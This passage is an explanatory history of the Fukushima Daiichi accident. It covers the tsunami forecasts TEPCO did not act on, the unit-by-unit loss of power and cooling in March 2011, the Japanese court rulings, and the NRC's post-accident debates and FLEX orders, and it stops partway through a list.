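The new design tsunami height of 5.7 meters was 1.7 meters above the level where the pumps stood. TEPCO raised the pumps and did some waterproofing, but openings near ground level were still not watertight in 2011. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), did not review the calculation or change the license. According to the IAEA, Japanese reports from before the accident said that the regulator had no authority to change an existing plant's design basis.

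### The government forecast and the 15.7-meter calculation

Also in 2002, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion came to a different view of the trench. Its seismologists noted three large tsunami-producing earthquakes there in about 400 years, none known to have been off Fukushima, but concluded that one of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench. They put the chance of this within 30 years at about 20 percent for the whole trench and about 6 percent for any particular stretch.

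The headquarters rated its own confidence in the forecast's location and probability as fairly low. Another government body, the Central Disaster Management Council, considered the forecast for the country's general disaster planning but set it aside in 2007, because it thought it unclear whether anyone could assume a tsunami source where no earthquake had been recorded. That was a defensible choice for deciding where towns should build seawalls, but a nuclear plant has to withstand much rarer events.

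In 2008 TEPCO used the forecast to estimate the tsunami height at the plant. The headquarters had not specified how the sea floor would move, so TEPCO's engineers took a model of the 1896 Meiji Sanriku earthquake, whose tsunami had killed 22,000 people farther north, and placed it off Fukushima. They calculated a wave of 8.4 to 10.2 meters at the coast. Water rises further as it runs up a slope or piles against a wall, and the calculated level on land was 13.7 to 15.7 meters.

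The table puts this beside the other estimates for Fukushima Daiichi, most of them from the National Research Council.

| Year | Basis | Height at the coast (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Tide gauge, Chilean tsunami of 1960 | 3.1 |
| 2002 | JSCE method | 5.7 |
| 2007 | Disaster plans of two prefectures | 4.7 and about 5 |
| 2008 | Government forecast, with the 1896 earthquake moved south | 8.4–10.2 (13.7–15.7 on land) |
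| 2008 | Model of the Jogan tsunami of 869 | 8.7–9.2 |
| 2009 | JSCE method, newer data | 6.1 |
| 2011 | Actual tsunami | about 13 (mostly 14–15 on land) |

TEPCO did not adopt the 2008 result. In July of that year Sakae Muto, a senior executive in its nuclear division, decided that the company would ask JSCE to study the question further. TEPCO later said it had not been convinced the simulations were reliable. By March 2011 it had made no changes at the plant in response to the result.

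TEPCO reported to NISA on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident, but accounts differ about what it reported. Acton and Hibbs (2012), in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, a Carnegie Endowment study, say it was the 2008 simulations. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, seem to say it was the 2009 figure of 6.1 meters, but they cite Acton and Hibbs for this, so the earlier account is more reliable. Acton and Hibbs connect the result of more than 15 meters with the Jogan earthquake, but the National Research Council and the IAEA treat the two 2008 calculations as separate, and the 15.7-meter result came from the one based on the government forecast.

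### The Jogan tsunami and a once-in-1,000-years event

In July 869 a tsunami flooded the plain around what is now Sendai, north of Fukushima. A 1974 catalog of Pacific tsunamis gave it one of the highest intensities in Japan and cited 19 studies of it, the latest from 1969. The tsunami engineers Synolakis and Kânoğlu point to this catalog in response to some people's argument, made after the accident, that nobody had documented the event until 2001.

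Geologists later found layers of sand that large waves had left inland, and concluded that such tsunamis had struck the region about once every 1,000 years. An event that rare sounds remote, but a power plant runs for decades. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance of escaping it for 40 years in a row is 0.999 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 0.96. The chance that it happens at least once is the remainder,

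1 − (1 − 1/1,000)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.039

or about 4 percent. Ten sites with separate hazards of this size would have a one in three chance that at least one of them is hit in 40 years.

TEPCO's second 2008 calculation used a model of the Jogan earthquake by the seismologist Kenji Satake and colleagues, and gave a tsunami height of 8.7 to 9.2 meters at Fukushima Daiichi. The main buildings stood at 10 meters, so a repeat of the Jogan tsunami might have narrowly spared them, though the table of estimates does not show how far the wave would have run up on land. It would certainly have submerged the seawater pumps. By TEPCO's own figures, the plant had roughly a 4 percent chance over its life of losing its seawater cooling to such a repeat. That estimate uses a 1,000-year interval between tsunamis, which comes from the region farther north and may be somewhat too pessimistic for Fukushima.

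In 2006 TEPCO used an experimental probabilistic method to estimate that a tsunami above 10 meters would occur between once in 100,000 and once in a million years. TEPCO did not treat this as the real frequency. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the geology, because if a wave of about 9 meters comes every 1,000 years, one a meter higher is unlikely to be 100 times rarer.

TEPCO said it needed more evidence about the deposits before it could act on the Jogan model, and it searched the coast near the plant. Synolakis and Kânoğlu report two versions of what it found. In one, it found no trace of a tsunami, and in the other, it found deposits north of the plant, no more than 4 meters above sea level, which it considered unimportant. Finding nothing at the site would have proved little, because a bluff stood there until the 1960s and no wave of this kind would have left sand on top of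 it.

### Onagawa, Tokai and Le Blayais

Onagawa, about 120 kilometers north of Fukushima Daiichi, was the nuclear plant closest to the 2011 earthquake. The tsunami there was also about 13 meters high. The main site stood at 14.8 meters and stayed dry, and all three reactors shut down safely.

The design tsunami in the 1970 permit for Onagawa's first reactor was only 2 to 3 meters, lower than Fukushima's, so the official estimate does not explain the difference. But its owner, Tohoku Electric, had formed a committee of civil engineers in 1968 that also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611. Although the committee did not know how high those tsunamis had reached at the site, it chose a ground level of 14.8 meters. In 1987 the company studied deposits from the 869 Jogan tsunami on the Sendai plain and raised its tsunami estimate to 9.1 meters. The JSCE method gave 13.6 meters in 2002.

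The tsunami risk was easier to recognize at Onagawa than at Fukushima Daiichi, because Onagawa's coast is a series of narrow inlets that amplify tsunamis, and tsunami heights of up to 38 meters had been recorded farther north. Onagawa also had little margin, since the earthquake lowered the site's elevation by about a meter, to 13.8 meters, and the water stopped less than a meter below that.

A modest correction helped a third plant, Tokai Daini, keep two of its three emergency generators running in 2011. In 2007 Ibaraki Prefecture, south of Fukushima, prepared a disaster plan with its own model of a local tsunami. The plant's owner then recalculated the tsunami height at its site and decided to build a wall around its seawater pumps. Synolakis and Kânoğlu say the wall was finished on 9 March 2011, two days before the tsunami. Workers had not yet sealed the pipe openings into one of the two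 pump pits, so that pit flooded and the plant lost one generator. The other pit stayed dry. TEPCO had also used Ibaraki's plan to check Fukushima Daiichi, calculated a height of 4.7 meters, and concluded that it needed to do nothing.

Japan also had a warning from abroad. In December 1999 a storm drove water over the dikes at Le Blayais, a French plant on the Gironde estuary, flooding parts of two reactor units and cutting some of the power. The French regulator treated this as a failure in how plants estimated floods, and ordered all 19 nuclear stations to reconsider every cause of flooding and combination of causes. Some raised their dikes, and all had to waterproof rooms that held emergency equipment. The work took seven years and cost the owner 110 million euros, or about 6 million per station.

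Japanese officials knew about Le Blayais, but according to industry officials interviewed by Acton and Hibbs, the country's experts did not use the flood there to re-examine their own plants rigorously. The lesson about sealing rooms applied whatever the source of the water, though the comparison may have seemed weak because the French flood came from a storm and the danger in Japan was a tsunami.

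### The case that the accident was preventable

Acton and Hibbs argue that TEPCO and NISA fell behind international practice. They gave too little weight to evidence that large tsunamis occurred about once every 1,000 years and modeled the danger poorly, and NISA did not check the modeling. Had TEPCO and NISA done better, they "might" have predicted a tsunami as large as the one in 2011. Acton and Hibbs chose "might" because hazards are hard to predict and warnings are easier to recognize afterwards. They are more confident about the remedies. TEPCO could have moved generators and batteries uphill or put them in watertight rooms, sealed the connections to the reactors, and protected the pumps or added another way to remove heat.

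The second half of this argument is stronger than the first, because a plant with sealed rooms does not need an accurate tsunami forecast. Taiwan's Chinshan plant, whose design was essentially the same as that of two of the Fukushima reactors, had gas-turbine generators at 22 meters and water reservoirs at 62 meters, although its design tsunami was less than 11 meters. Several European plants had extra generators in bunkers.

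Synolakis and Kânoğlu say that experienced tsunami engineers would not have made TEPCO's mistakes. They base this partly on the work of Masataka Ando, a Japanese seismologist who had argued that earthquakes along a subduction zone (where one plate slides under another) vary in size, so the last large one need not be the largest possible. Good practice was therefore to assume that the largest event on record could happen anywhere along the coast being assessed. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, other researchers suggested that any subduction zone might produce a magnitude 9 earthquake.

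They also criticize a study that TEPCO presented in November 2010, after another large Chilean earthquake. TEPCO added 1.3 meters of tide to a 4.4-meter tsunami and got 5.7 meters, the same total as before. It had simulated the coast on a grid of 20-meter squares, which was too coarse to represent the plant's small harbor properly. It also seems to have assumed that the water would flood the land to the same height it reached at the shore.

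Synolakis and Kânoğlu estimate that placing the generators 6 meters higher would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and probably saved the plant. This looks too optimistic. The tsunami also flooded the panels that distributed electricity to the pumps, so a dry generator might have had no working panel to connect to. For such reasons, the more cautious National Research Council thought that defending the plant against a 10-meter wave might have required major changes to the harbor, and that raising the electrical equipment might not have been enough. Synolakis and Kânoğlu reply that during a blackout on the Greek island of Thera in 2013, crews brought in generators by ferry in less than a day. Restoring power to a town is much simpler than restoring it to a reactor, but TEPCO had more than two years to act after the 2008 calculation, and Tokai Daini had walled in its pumps in only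 about three.

The Japanese parliament, the Diet, set up its own inquiry into the accident. The inquiry's executive summary, NAIIC (2012), describes it as the first independent commission the Diet had chartered. Its ten members, who included a seismologist, two lawyers and two doctors, held 900 hours of hearings. They concluded that the accident was "manmade" and the result of "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", as quoted in beSpacific's *Report*. Nuclear Engineering International's *a manmade accident* summarizes the finding on NISA as "regulatory capture", in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The commission also found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the main site could cut off all the plant's power.

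That last finding matters most for the dispute because it shows that they understood how a flood would damage the plant and disagreed only about whether one was likely enough to act on. The finding of collusion helps explain why nobody pressed the question, but it does not by itself show that an independent regulator would have accepted the forecast.

### The courts' answers

Skeptics accept much of this history but doubt that it made the accident foreseeable. An article from the Rising Powers Initiative calls the evidence before 2011 inconclusive and questions whether Japanese regulators were any more negligent than those in other countries. The official hazard map included earthquakes off this coast, but of about magnitude 7.7, and it did not account for several zones rupturing together, as they did in 2011. The government forecast was for a rupture 200 kilometers long and 50 wide, but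 the actual one was about 500 by 200.

Japanese courts considered the question in three kinds of case. In the first, about 3,700 people sued the state for failing to make TEPCO protect the plant. The Supreme Court ruled against them three to one on 17 June 2022.

The majority considered what would have happened if the minister had ordered TEPCO to act on the 2002 forecast, without deciding whether the forecast was reliable. It reasoned that TEPCO would have built a seawall designed for the calculated tsunami, which was highest at the southern end of the site. The real earthquake was much larger than the forecast one, and water also came over the eastern side, so the wall would probably not have kept it out. The majority concluded that the state was not liable because an order would not have prevented the accident.

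Justice Mamoru Miura dissented. He thought the state should have required TEPCO to act on the forecast, and that a careful regulator would not have relied on a seawall alone. TEPCO could also have made the buildings watertight, which would probably have prevented the accident.

Their disagreement was therefore about engineering practice. The majority reasoned that Japanese plants had met tsunami risks by keeping the site dry, and that nobody had shown a regulator would have required sealed buildings as well. But the owners of Le Blayais and Tokai Daini had sealed equipment against water before 2011, which weakens that reasoning. The majority does have a point that a seawall built to the height of a calculated wave can fail against a different wave, just as a design basis can fail to protect against a different accident.

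In the second case, prosecutors declined to charge TEPCO's managers, but a citizens' panel forced a trial of three former executives for professional negligence. The charges concerned more than 40 people, mostly hospital patients, who died after the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, and the High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023. Tsunehisa Katsumata, the former chairman, died in 2024, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court made the acquittals of the other two, Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, final.

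The courts held that the forecast had not given the executives reason to see a tsunami above 10 meters as a realistic possibility. The trial court also found that only stopping the reactors was certain to have prevented the accident in time. An executive would need strong evidence before doing that at a plant that supplied part of Tokyo's electricity. Criminal guilt also requires proof beyond reasonable doubt about particular people, so an acquittal is compatible with the view that TEPCO as a company should have done more.

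The judges disagreed in the third case, which used the lower standard of civil law. TEPCO shareholders sued former directors on the company's behalf. In July 2022, less than a month after the Supreme Court had cleared the state, the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen. It found the forecast reliable enough to require action, and held that waterproofing the main buildings and important rooms could have prevented the disaster. On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the judgment, finding that the forecast had not given the directors enough reason to order the plant stopped while TEPCO built defenses. The shareholders said they would appeal.

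Much of the disagreement comes from which remedy each side thinks the evidence has to justify. If the only remedy is to shut down a plant, a forecast that its makers considered shaky may well be too weak. Sealing doors and moving switchgear costs far less and needs much less evidence to justify it. The forecast gave a 6 percent chance in 30 years that a large earthquake would strike a given stretch of the trench, or about once in 500 years. Even if TEPCO had thought there was only one chance in ten that the seismologists were right, the risk would still have been about once in 5,000 years, twice as frequent as the once in 10,000 years that nuclear designers try to allow for.

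TEPCO and NISA were not required to make that comparison. Japan's 2006 safety guidelines, the first with a separate section on tsunamis, said plants should withstand a tsunami that might strike "very scarcely" during their operating life. The guidelines did not give a numerical probability for "very scarcely" and were not legally binding.

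## What the tsunami disabled at Fukushima Daiichi, March 2011

A magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, and for the next 50 minutes Fukushima Daiichi responded as its designers had planned. Control rods stopped Units 1, 2 and 3, the only reactors running. The shaking cut every connection to the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started. The ground under three of the reactors shook harder than the design allowed for, but the IAEA found no sign of damage to the main safety equipment, which engineers had designed with large margins against earthquakes.

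According to a timeline from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, a first tsunami of about 4 meters arrived at 15:27, and one of about 15 meters arrived at 15:35, exceeding TEPCO's highest adopted estimate of 6.1 meters. The larger wave left 4 to 5 meters of water around the buildings of Units 1 to 4, and two operators drowned in a basement.

### Where the electrical equipment stood

The tsunami reached the emergency generators, the pumps and the switchgear, the panels that distribute current from the generators to the pumps, according to the *Special Report on the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* (2011). INPO, the American utilities' safety institute, compiled the report mostly from TEPCO's information. Flooding any one of the three can cut off a pump. Most generators and much of the switchgear stood in the basements of the turbine buildings. The wave also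 wrecked the seawater pumps on the shore, so the water-cooled generators would have overheated even if their rooms had stayed dry.

TEPCO had some protection against losing the seawater pumps because it had added air-cooled generators to Units 2, 4 and 6. Those for Units 2 and 4 stood on the ground floor of a separate building and appear to have survived, but their switchgear was in that building's basement, which flooded.

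Within minutes, the tsunami cut off power from all seven generators available at Units 1 to 4. An eighth was out for maintenance. If each generator had a 5 percent chance of failing, as in the earlier blackout example, and the failures were independent, all seven would fail together about once in 1.3 billion attempts.

### Losing direct current as well

Okamoto (2021), in *Discussion on Station Blackout*, distinguishes a station blackout, in which batteries still supply direct current, from the loss of all electric power. Fukushima Daiichi's batteries were designed to last eight hours, but the flood reached the batteries, panels or connections of Units 1, 2 and 4, and those units lost direct current within 10 to 15 minutes.

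Batteries power the gauges and the controls for valves and steam-driven pumps, though they cannot run large pumps. Without batteries, the operators of Units 1 and 2 were in a dark control room and could not see the water level or pressure in either reactor.

Without direct current, the crew also could not open the relief valves that lower a reactor's pressure. The remaining sources of water, a diesel fire pump and fire engines, could inject only when the reactor was below about 8 bar, and Unit 1 was still at about 70 bar that evening.

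The three cores melted at very different times. The table combines the IAEA's estimates with times from INPO.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery power lasted | 10–15 minutes | 10–15 minutes | About two days |
| Last high-pressure cooling ended | 11 March, about 15:34 | 14 March, about 13:00 | 13 March, 02:42 |
| Core damage began (hours after the tsunami) | 4–5 | 76 | 43 |
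| Explosion in the reactor building | 12 March, 15:36 | None | 14 March, 11:01 |

### Unit 1: the isolation condenser

Unit 1 had an older cooling system called an isolation condenser. Steam from the reactor flows through tubes in a tank of cold water, condenses, and runs back by gravity, so the system needs no pump. Its two loops held enough water for eight hours of cooling.

Unit 1's isolation condenser started automatically six minutes after the earthquake and cooled the reactor faster than the permitted 55 °C an hour, a limit meant to protect the steel vessel from stress. The operators followed their procedure and opened and closed a valve on one loop to control the cooling. They last closed it at about 15:34, a few minutes before the power failed.

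Leaving the condenser valve open might not have helped. Yamaguchi (2015) explains that the condenser's isolation valves were designed to close if they lost direct current, to seal radioactivity inside the containment. Direct current failed while there was still alternating current to drive the valves shut, and their closing cut off cooling to the undamaged reactor. Then the alternating current failed too, and nobody could reopen the valves inside the containment.

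At 18:18 some indicator lights came back, and an operator opened the two valves he could control. Steam appeared at the condenser's vent and then faded. At 18:25 he closed one of the valves, and INPO could not determine why. That September, inspectors found that loop's tank still 65 percent full, which suggests that the loop had removed little heat after the tsunami.

At 21:19 workers restored a water gauge with temporary power, and it showed water about 20 centimeters above the fuel. The IAEA estimated that the core had by then been melting, or close to it, for an hour. The gauge compares the reactor's water with a column of water in a reference pipe, and the water in that pipe had probably boiled, which makes the reading too high. As at Three Mile Island, the gauge overstated how much water covered the fuel. The molten core probably broke through the bottom of the vessel before midnight,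 and workers first injected water from a fire engine at 04:00 the next morning.

Even then, the flow to Unit 1 averaged less than 38 liters a minute for the first hours, or about 0.6 kilograms a second, according to INPO. A day after shutdown, a large reactor boils away about 13 kilograms of water a second. Unit 1 was smaller but still needed many times the flow it was getting.

The pressure in the containment had risen to about twice its design value. Vents added in the 1990s could release gas to the stack through valves and a rupture disc, a metal plate that bursts at a set pressure. The site superintendent ordered preparations for venting around midnight, and the vent opened some 14 hours later. Part of the delay came from waiting for nearby residents to leave, which the procedures did not strictly require. The rest came from difficulty opening the valves. The first team opened one by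 hand. The second turned back because of the radiation, and one of its members received 106 millisieverts, above the emergency limit of 100. Workers then opened another valve with a portable air compressor found in a subcontractor's office, and the pressure was falling by 14:30.

Forty workers dragged a 200-meter cable weighing more than a ton through the debris to connect a mobile generator to undamaged equipment in Unit 2 that could also serve Unit 1. They finished at 15:30 on 12 March. Six minutes later, hydrogen exploded in the Unit 1 reactor building, and debris from the explosion wrecked the cable, the generator and the hoses workers had just laid to carry seawater.

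### Unit 3: thirty-five hours of steam-driven cooling

Units 2 and 3 had a different system for cooling an isolated reactor, in which steam from the reactor drives a small turbine that drives a pump. The system needs direct current only for its controls. Unit 3 still had some batteries, and its crew followed the blackout procedure, switching off unneeded equipment to make them last.

Unit 3's cooling pump stopped at 11:36 on 12 March, after more than 20 hours, and operators could not restart it. An hour later a larger steam-driven pump, part of the emergency core cooling system, started automatically. Its designers had sized it to refill a leaking reactor quickly. Unit 3 had no leak, and the pump drew so much steam that the reactor's pressure fell below the turbine's intended operating range. After 14 hours the operators feared that the turbine would fail and release radioactive steam outside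 the containment.

Operators at Unit 3 shut off the high-pressure coolant injection pump at 02:42 on 13 March, planning to switch to the diesel fire pump because the reactor pressure was now low enough. But the relief valves needed to keep the pressure down would not open. The pressure quickly rose too high for the fire pump to inject water, and the operators could not restart the pump they had stopped. INPO's earlier account has the injection pump tripping by itself, but the IAEA, which had later investigations to draw on, reports that the operators stopped it.

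Workers collected batteries from cars to power the relief valves. The pressure dropped at about 09:08, probably because of an automatic signal that the IAEA suspects was false, and water injection resumed at 09:25, after almost seven hours. The site superintendent had postponed using a seawater line that was ready because he took a telephone call from TEPCO's headquarters as an order to use fresh water first. This probably mattered less than the reactor's pressure, which was too high to inject either.

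### Unit 2: cooling that nobody could see

The steam-driven pump in Unit 2 shut off automatically at 15:28 on 11 March because the reactor had enough water. The operators restarted it shortly before the power failed. Its valves, unlike those of Unit 1's condenser, stay in position when they lose power. The pump was designed to run for at least four hours, but it ran for about 68 without direct current or operator control.

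The crew did not know that Unit 2's cooling pump was still running. At 21:01 on the first evening, plant staff told the government that Unit 2's core would be uncovered by about 21:40, and the Prime Minister ordered the national government's first evacuation, out to 3 kilometers. Meanwhile, the core of Unit 1, which shared a control room with Unit 2, was melting. Checking the pump meant walking through a dark, flooded building, and a job that normally took ten minutes took over an hour. The first team heard only a faint metallic sound. A second team read the pump's pressure on a local gauge, and at 02:55 staff knew that Unit 2 had cooling and that they could concentrate on Unit 1.

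On 13 March workers opened the valves on Unit 2's vent line and laid out hoses for seawater. The explosion at Unit 3 the next morning closed one of the vent valves and damaged the hoses and a fire engine. About two hours later Unit 2's steam-driven pump failed.

By about 18:00 the operators had connected enough car batteries to open a relief valve. This lowered the reactor pressure but also let out much of the remaining water as steam, so fire engines had to inject more water at once. One engine had run out of fuel, and injection began only at 19:54. The operators could not vent the containment, and its pressure rose well above the design value. Early on 15 March workers heard a loud noise, and by late morning the containment pressure had fallen sharply, most likely because the containment had failed. At 09:00 a monitor at the main gate recorded nearly 12 millisieverts an hour, the highest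 reading there since the accident began.

### How each unit made the others worse

After the first explosion, workers left the area for about two hours and returned to radioactive rubble. Unit 1 went without water for nearly four hours. The blast knocked open a panel in the wall of Unit 2's reactor building. The opening probably prevented an explosion there by letting hydrogen out, but radioactive gas later escaped through it too.

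Units 1 and 3 also drew their seawater from the same pit, which the tsunami had filled. When the pit ran low at 01:10 on 14 March, plant staff kept the remaining water for Unit 3. Crews were about to resume injection at Unit 1 when Unit 3 exploded, injuring 11 workers and destroying the hoses again. Unit 1 received no water for 18 hours.

Unit 4's reactor contained no fuel, but its building exploded on 15 March because hydrogen from Unit 3 had flowed into it through shared ventilation pipes. Workers suspected that the fuel in Unit 4's storage pool had overheated, and without gauges they could not check. Helicopters and water cannon soon poured water toward the pools. Later inspections showed that the water in Unit 4's pool had never fallen to the level of the fuel.

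Nitrogen kept the hydrogen from burning inside the containments, as American rules for this type of containment were meant to ensure, but hydrogen leaked into the reactor buildings, which contained ordinary air.

### Why the procedures did not fit

Unit 3's crew still had working gauges, so they could use symptom-based procedures. The crews of Units 1, 2 and 4 had lost theirs, and had no procedures for losing both AC and DC power. To vent Unit 1, operators worked out a method by flashlight, using drawings and a whiteboard, because the written procedure assumed that the valves had power. They could not contact teams in the field, so each team had to come back before the next one left.

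Some of the operators' instructions worked against them. TEPCO's guidance allowed venting the containment at its maximum operating pressure if the core was intact. If the core might be damaged, operators were to wait until the pressure approached twice that value, since venting would release radioactivity. Waiting is reasonable if the containment will hold while the crew prepares and the vent can be opened from the control room. At Unit 1, waiting gave gas more time to leak through the seals and kept the pressure too high for the fire engines to inject water.

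### Short blackouts, quick help and one unit at a time

In a 1990 design guide that was still in effect in 2011, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission asked plants to cope only with a "short-term" loss of alternating current. The Japan Times' *Long term power loss not foreseen in nuclear guidelines* (2011) quotes a note to the guide saying that "no particular considerations are necessary" for a long one. The commission assumed that workers would soon restore the grid or that backup power would suffice.

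The commission had a chance to change this in October 1992, when a working group was discussing a revision. That month, the commission's secretariat asked the utilities to explain in writing why they need not consider blackouts longer than 30 minutes, according to The Japan Times' *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (2012). TEPCO replied that safety would be sufficient if plants were properly managed, and cited the reliability of emergency power.

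NRC staff who later compared Japanese and American rules noted that the Japanese commission's guides were not legal requirements, so TEPCO could do more than the guide asked. It did, providing eight hours of battery power, compared with the 30 minutes under discussion in 1992. But Units 1 and 2 were without normal alternating current for nine days, and Units 3 and 4 for more than 14. The 1988 American blackout rule did not require any plant to cope for longer than eight hours either.

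Planners also expected help to arrive soon. Earthquake damage and traffic jams on the roads delayed the first mobile generator's arrival until about 22:00, more than six hours after the blackout began. Helicopters could not lift the generators. By the next morning 23 power vehicles had arrived, but workers had almost nowhere to connect them because the switchgear had flooded. The tsunami had ruined one of the plant's three fire engines, and broken roads had cut off another.

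The third assumption was that an accident would affect only one unit. In the late 1990s or soon after, TEPCO had linked the units in pairs so that one could draw electricity from the other if a generator failed. On 11 March, both units in each of the pairs 1–2 and 3–4 lost AC power, so neither could supply the other. When staff requested a fire engine for Unit 3 on 12 March, every available one was at Unit 1.

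### Units 5 and 6, and Fukushima Daini

One of the air-cooled generators, at Unit 6, kept working. It stood above the water, and its switchgear partly survived. Because Units 5 and 6 were linked, workers could run power to Unit 5 about 16 hours after the blackout began. They restarted its normal cooling system and got water into the reactor on 14 March, and both units reached cold shutdown on 20 March.

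The generator helped greatly, but these units also had other advantages. Their ground was 3 meters higher, and both reactors had been shut down for months, so their fuel was producing far less heat. Unit 5's pressure took about 10 hours to rise enough to open a relief valve. If Unit 5 had been running, workers would have had much less time to lay the cable.

TEPCO's nearby Fukushima Daini plant is a better comparison because its reactors were running when the earthquake struck. One power line from the grid survived there, workers ran temporary cables to pumps that had lost their supply, and no core melted. TEPCO's published timelines follow the reactors through to cold shutdown. The comparison is not exact, because less water reached Daini's buildings. Daini's crews also had to improvise, but they had a working source of electricity.

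### What the IAEA concluded

The IAEA assessed the accident against three functions that a reactor must always perform. The plant kept control of the chain reaction in all six units, but it lost heat removal in Units 1 to 3 and then lost confinement of radioactive material. The IAEA also considered the levels of defense in depth, the first three of which are normal operation, the systems that correct an upset, and the safety systems for design-basis accidents. The flood defeated all three at once. The fourth level, the measures for a severe accident, needed power and gauges that the flood had also disabled.

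The IAEA's report on the accident traced the plant's lack of preparation partly to flaws in TEPCO's analysis. The company's risk assessments had not considered flooding inside the buildings and were optimistic about what operators could do, and its severe accident guidelines did not cover a loss of power at several units. The agency's Director General, Yukiya Amano, attributed these gaps to a widespread belief in Japan that a nuclear accident of this size was "simply unthinkable".

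The IAEA says that the loss of power, gauges and controls made it impossible to stop the accident's progress. That is convincing for Unit 1, where the crew had four or five hours, did not know that the condenser was off, and had no other way to cool the core. It is less convincing for Units 2 and 3. Unit 3 had cooling for 35 hours and Unit 2 for nearly three days, and the IAEA attributes the melting partly to delays in lowering the reactors' pressure. At the end, the crews lacked a few charged batteries, some compressed air and a plan for using them. TEPCO could have stored all of these on the hill 25 meters above the reactors, where its emergency center stayed dry.

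## What regulators required after Fukushima, 2011–2026

Twelve days after the tsunami, the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, ordered a review of the agency's own rules. Six senior staff members finished it in about 90 days. Their report, *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* (Miller, Cubbage and colleagues, 2011), concluded that a similar accident was unlikely in the United States and that American plants could keep running. It also found that decades of additions had turned the NRC's rules into a "patchwork", and that the agency's approach was incomplete without a strong program for dealing with the unexpected.

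### A list that stayed the same

The task force traced the patchwork of requirements to the list of design-basis events that the AEC had drawn up in the 1960s. Whenever a new danger was discovered later, the NRC wrote a separate rule for it and left the list unchanged. The task force sorted the requirements into layers that the NRC had treated very differently.

| | Design-basis accidents | Events with their own rule | Voluntary measures |
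|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Large pipe break | Station blackout, failure to shut down | Guidelines for handling a melted core |
| Quality standards for equipment | Strict | Lighter | None set by the NRC |
| Attention from NRC inspectors | Most | Less | Little |

The list also influenced which legal test applied. The NRC had usually treated protection against design-basis events as "adequate protection" and most other measures as enhancements. Enhancements had to pass a cost-benefit test, which tends to make protection against rare accidents look too expensive. After September 2001, the NRC made an exception and required equipment for large fires and explosions as part of adequate protection. The task force argued that Fukushima justified doing the same for extreme natural events.

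The first recommendation of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2011 task force was a coherent framework with a new category, the "extended design basis". Risk assessment would help sort events by frequency. More frequent events would stay on the existing list of design-basis accidents under strict standards, and rarer but still important ones would go into the new category under standards suited to them. The scattered rules on blackout, failure to shut down, aircraft impact and large fires would move into one part of the regulations.

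The framework would not have created or abolished any requirement by itself, but it might have led to some voluntary measures becoming compulsory. It might also have moved the largest pipe breaks, which many in the industry had long considered unrealistic, to the lighter category.

The Center for Progressive Reform's short commentary *Going Beyond the 'Design-Basis Event'* went further and questioned whether anyone can choose such events well. It cited the flood defenses of New Orleans, whose planners excluded some historical hurricanes from their calculations as outliers. The new category would not have solved that problem, since someone would still have had to estimate the frequencies.

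### How the Commission closed the recommendation

The five commissioners who head the NRC postponed the first recommendation until the more urgent work was under way. In December 2013 the staff proposed a much smaller version. It would have named the new category and set a standard way to write rules for it, but it would have applied only to future rules. The staff also proposed a policy statement on defense in depth and a clearer policy on voluntary measures.

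NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2014) contains two opposite objections to this plan. George Apostolakis, a specialist in risk assessment, thought it fell far short of what the task force had intended. The staff had proposed a category without a method for deciding which events belonged in it. He wanted a systematic search at each plant, because even near-identical plants can have different weaknesses. At Indian Point, near New York, studies of two sister reactors had found different levels of risk with different causes. He also noted that the staff's cost estimate for such studies seemed to include work that owners were already doing.

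Kristine Svinicki thought even the small version was unnecessary. In her view, the NRC had shown through three years of orders and new equipment that it could add requirements case by case, and a new framework would take people away from that work. She also objected to the staff's plan to create the category through internal guidance. That would let them influence what counted as adequate protection without a public rulemaking, although the law gives that decision to the commissioners.

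The Commission closed the recommendation in May 2014 and told the staff to reconsider the category as part of a wider study of risk management. *Recommendations on Issues Related to Implementation of a Risk Management Regulatory Framework* (McCree, 2015) reported that the staff no longer wanted the category and would instead write internal instructions for drafting future rules, work that would need less than half of one full-time employee. Two staff members formally disagreed with the paper. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told EcoWatch, in *Fukushima Should Have Served as Wake-Up Call for U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016), that the rules would "remain full of holes".

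Svinicki's legal objection was sound, and the task force had itself asked for a rulemaking, but her evidence was weaker. The NRC's record since 2011 showed that it could respond quickly to an accident abroad. Apostolakis wanted to find accidents before they happened, and the task force had criticized the American record on this. WASH-1400 had identified blackout as an important risk in 1975, but the NRC did not issue its blackout rule until 1988. The NRC returned to the idea of sorting events by frequency in the rule it proposed in July 2026.

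### FLEX: functions instead of accidents

On 12 March 2012, the NRC issued three orders. One required reliable vents on General Electric's Mark I and Mark II containments. Crews at Fukushima had struggled to vent the Mark I type. In 2013, a new order replaced the vent order and required the vents to work even after a core had melted. Another of the 2012 orders required water-level gauges in the pools that hold used fuel. At Fukushima's Unit 4, crews had been unable to check the pool's water level.

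The third order, on mitigation strategies, was the largest change. It required owners to assume that, for whatever reason, the whole site had lost its alternating-current power and its normal access to the sea, river or lake that carries heat away. They had to show how they would keep or restore core cooling, containment protection and used-fuel cooling at every reactor on the site at once. The industry called its approach FLEX, for "diverse and flexible coping strategies", and divided it into three phases.

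- **Installed equipment.** For the first hours the plant relies on what is already connected, mainly pumps driven by the reactor's own steam. Operators switch off whatever they can spare to make the batteries last.
- **Portable equipment on site.** Crews then bring out pumps, generators, hoses and cables from storage. A generator recharges the batteries, which keeps the gauges and valves working, and the pumps take over when the steam-driven ones can no longer run. Owners keep one set for each reactor and a spare.
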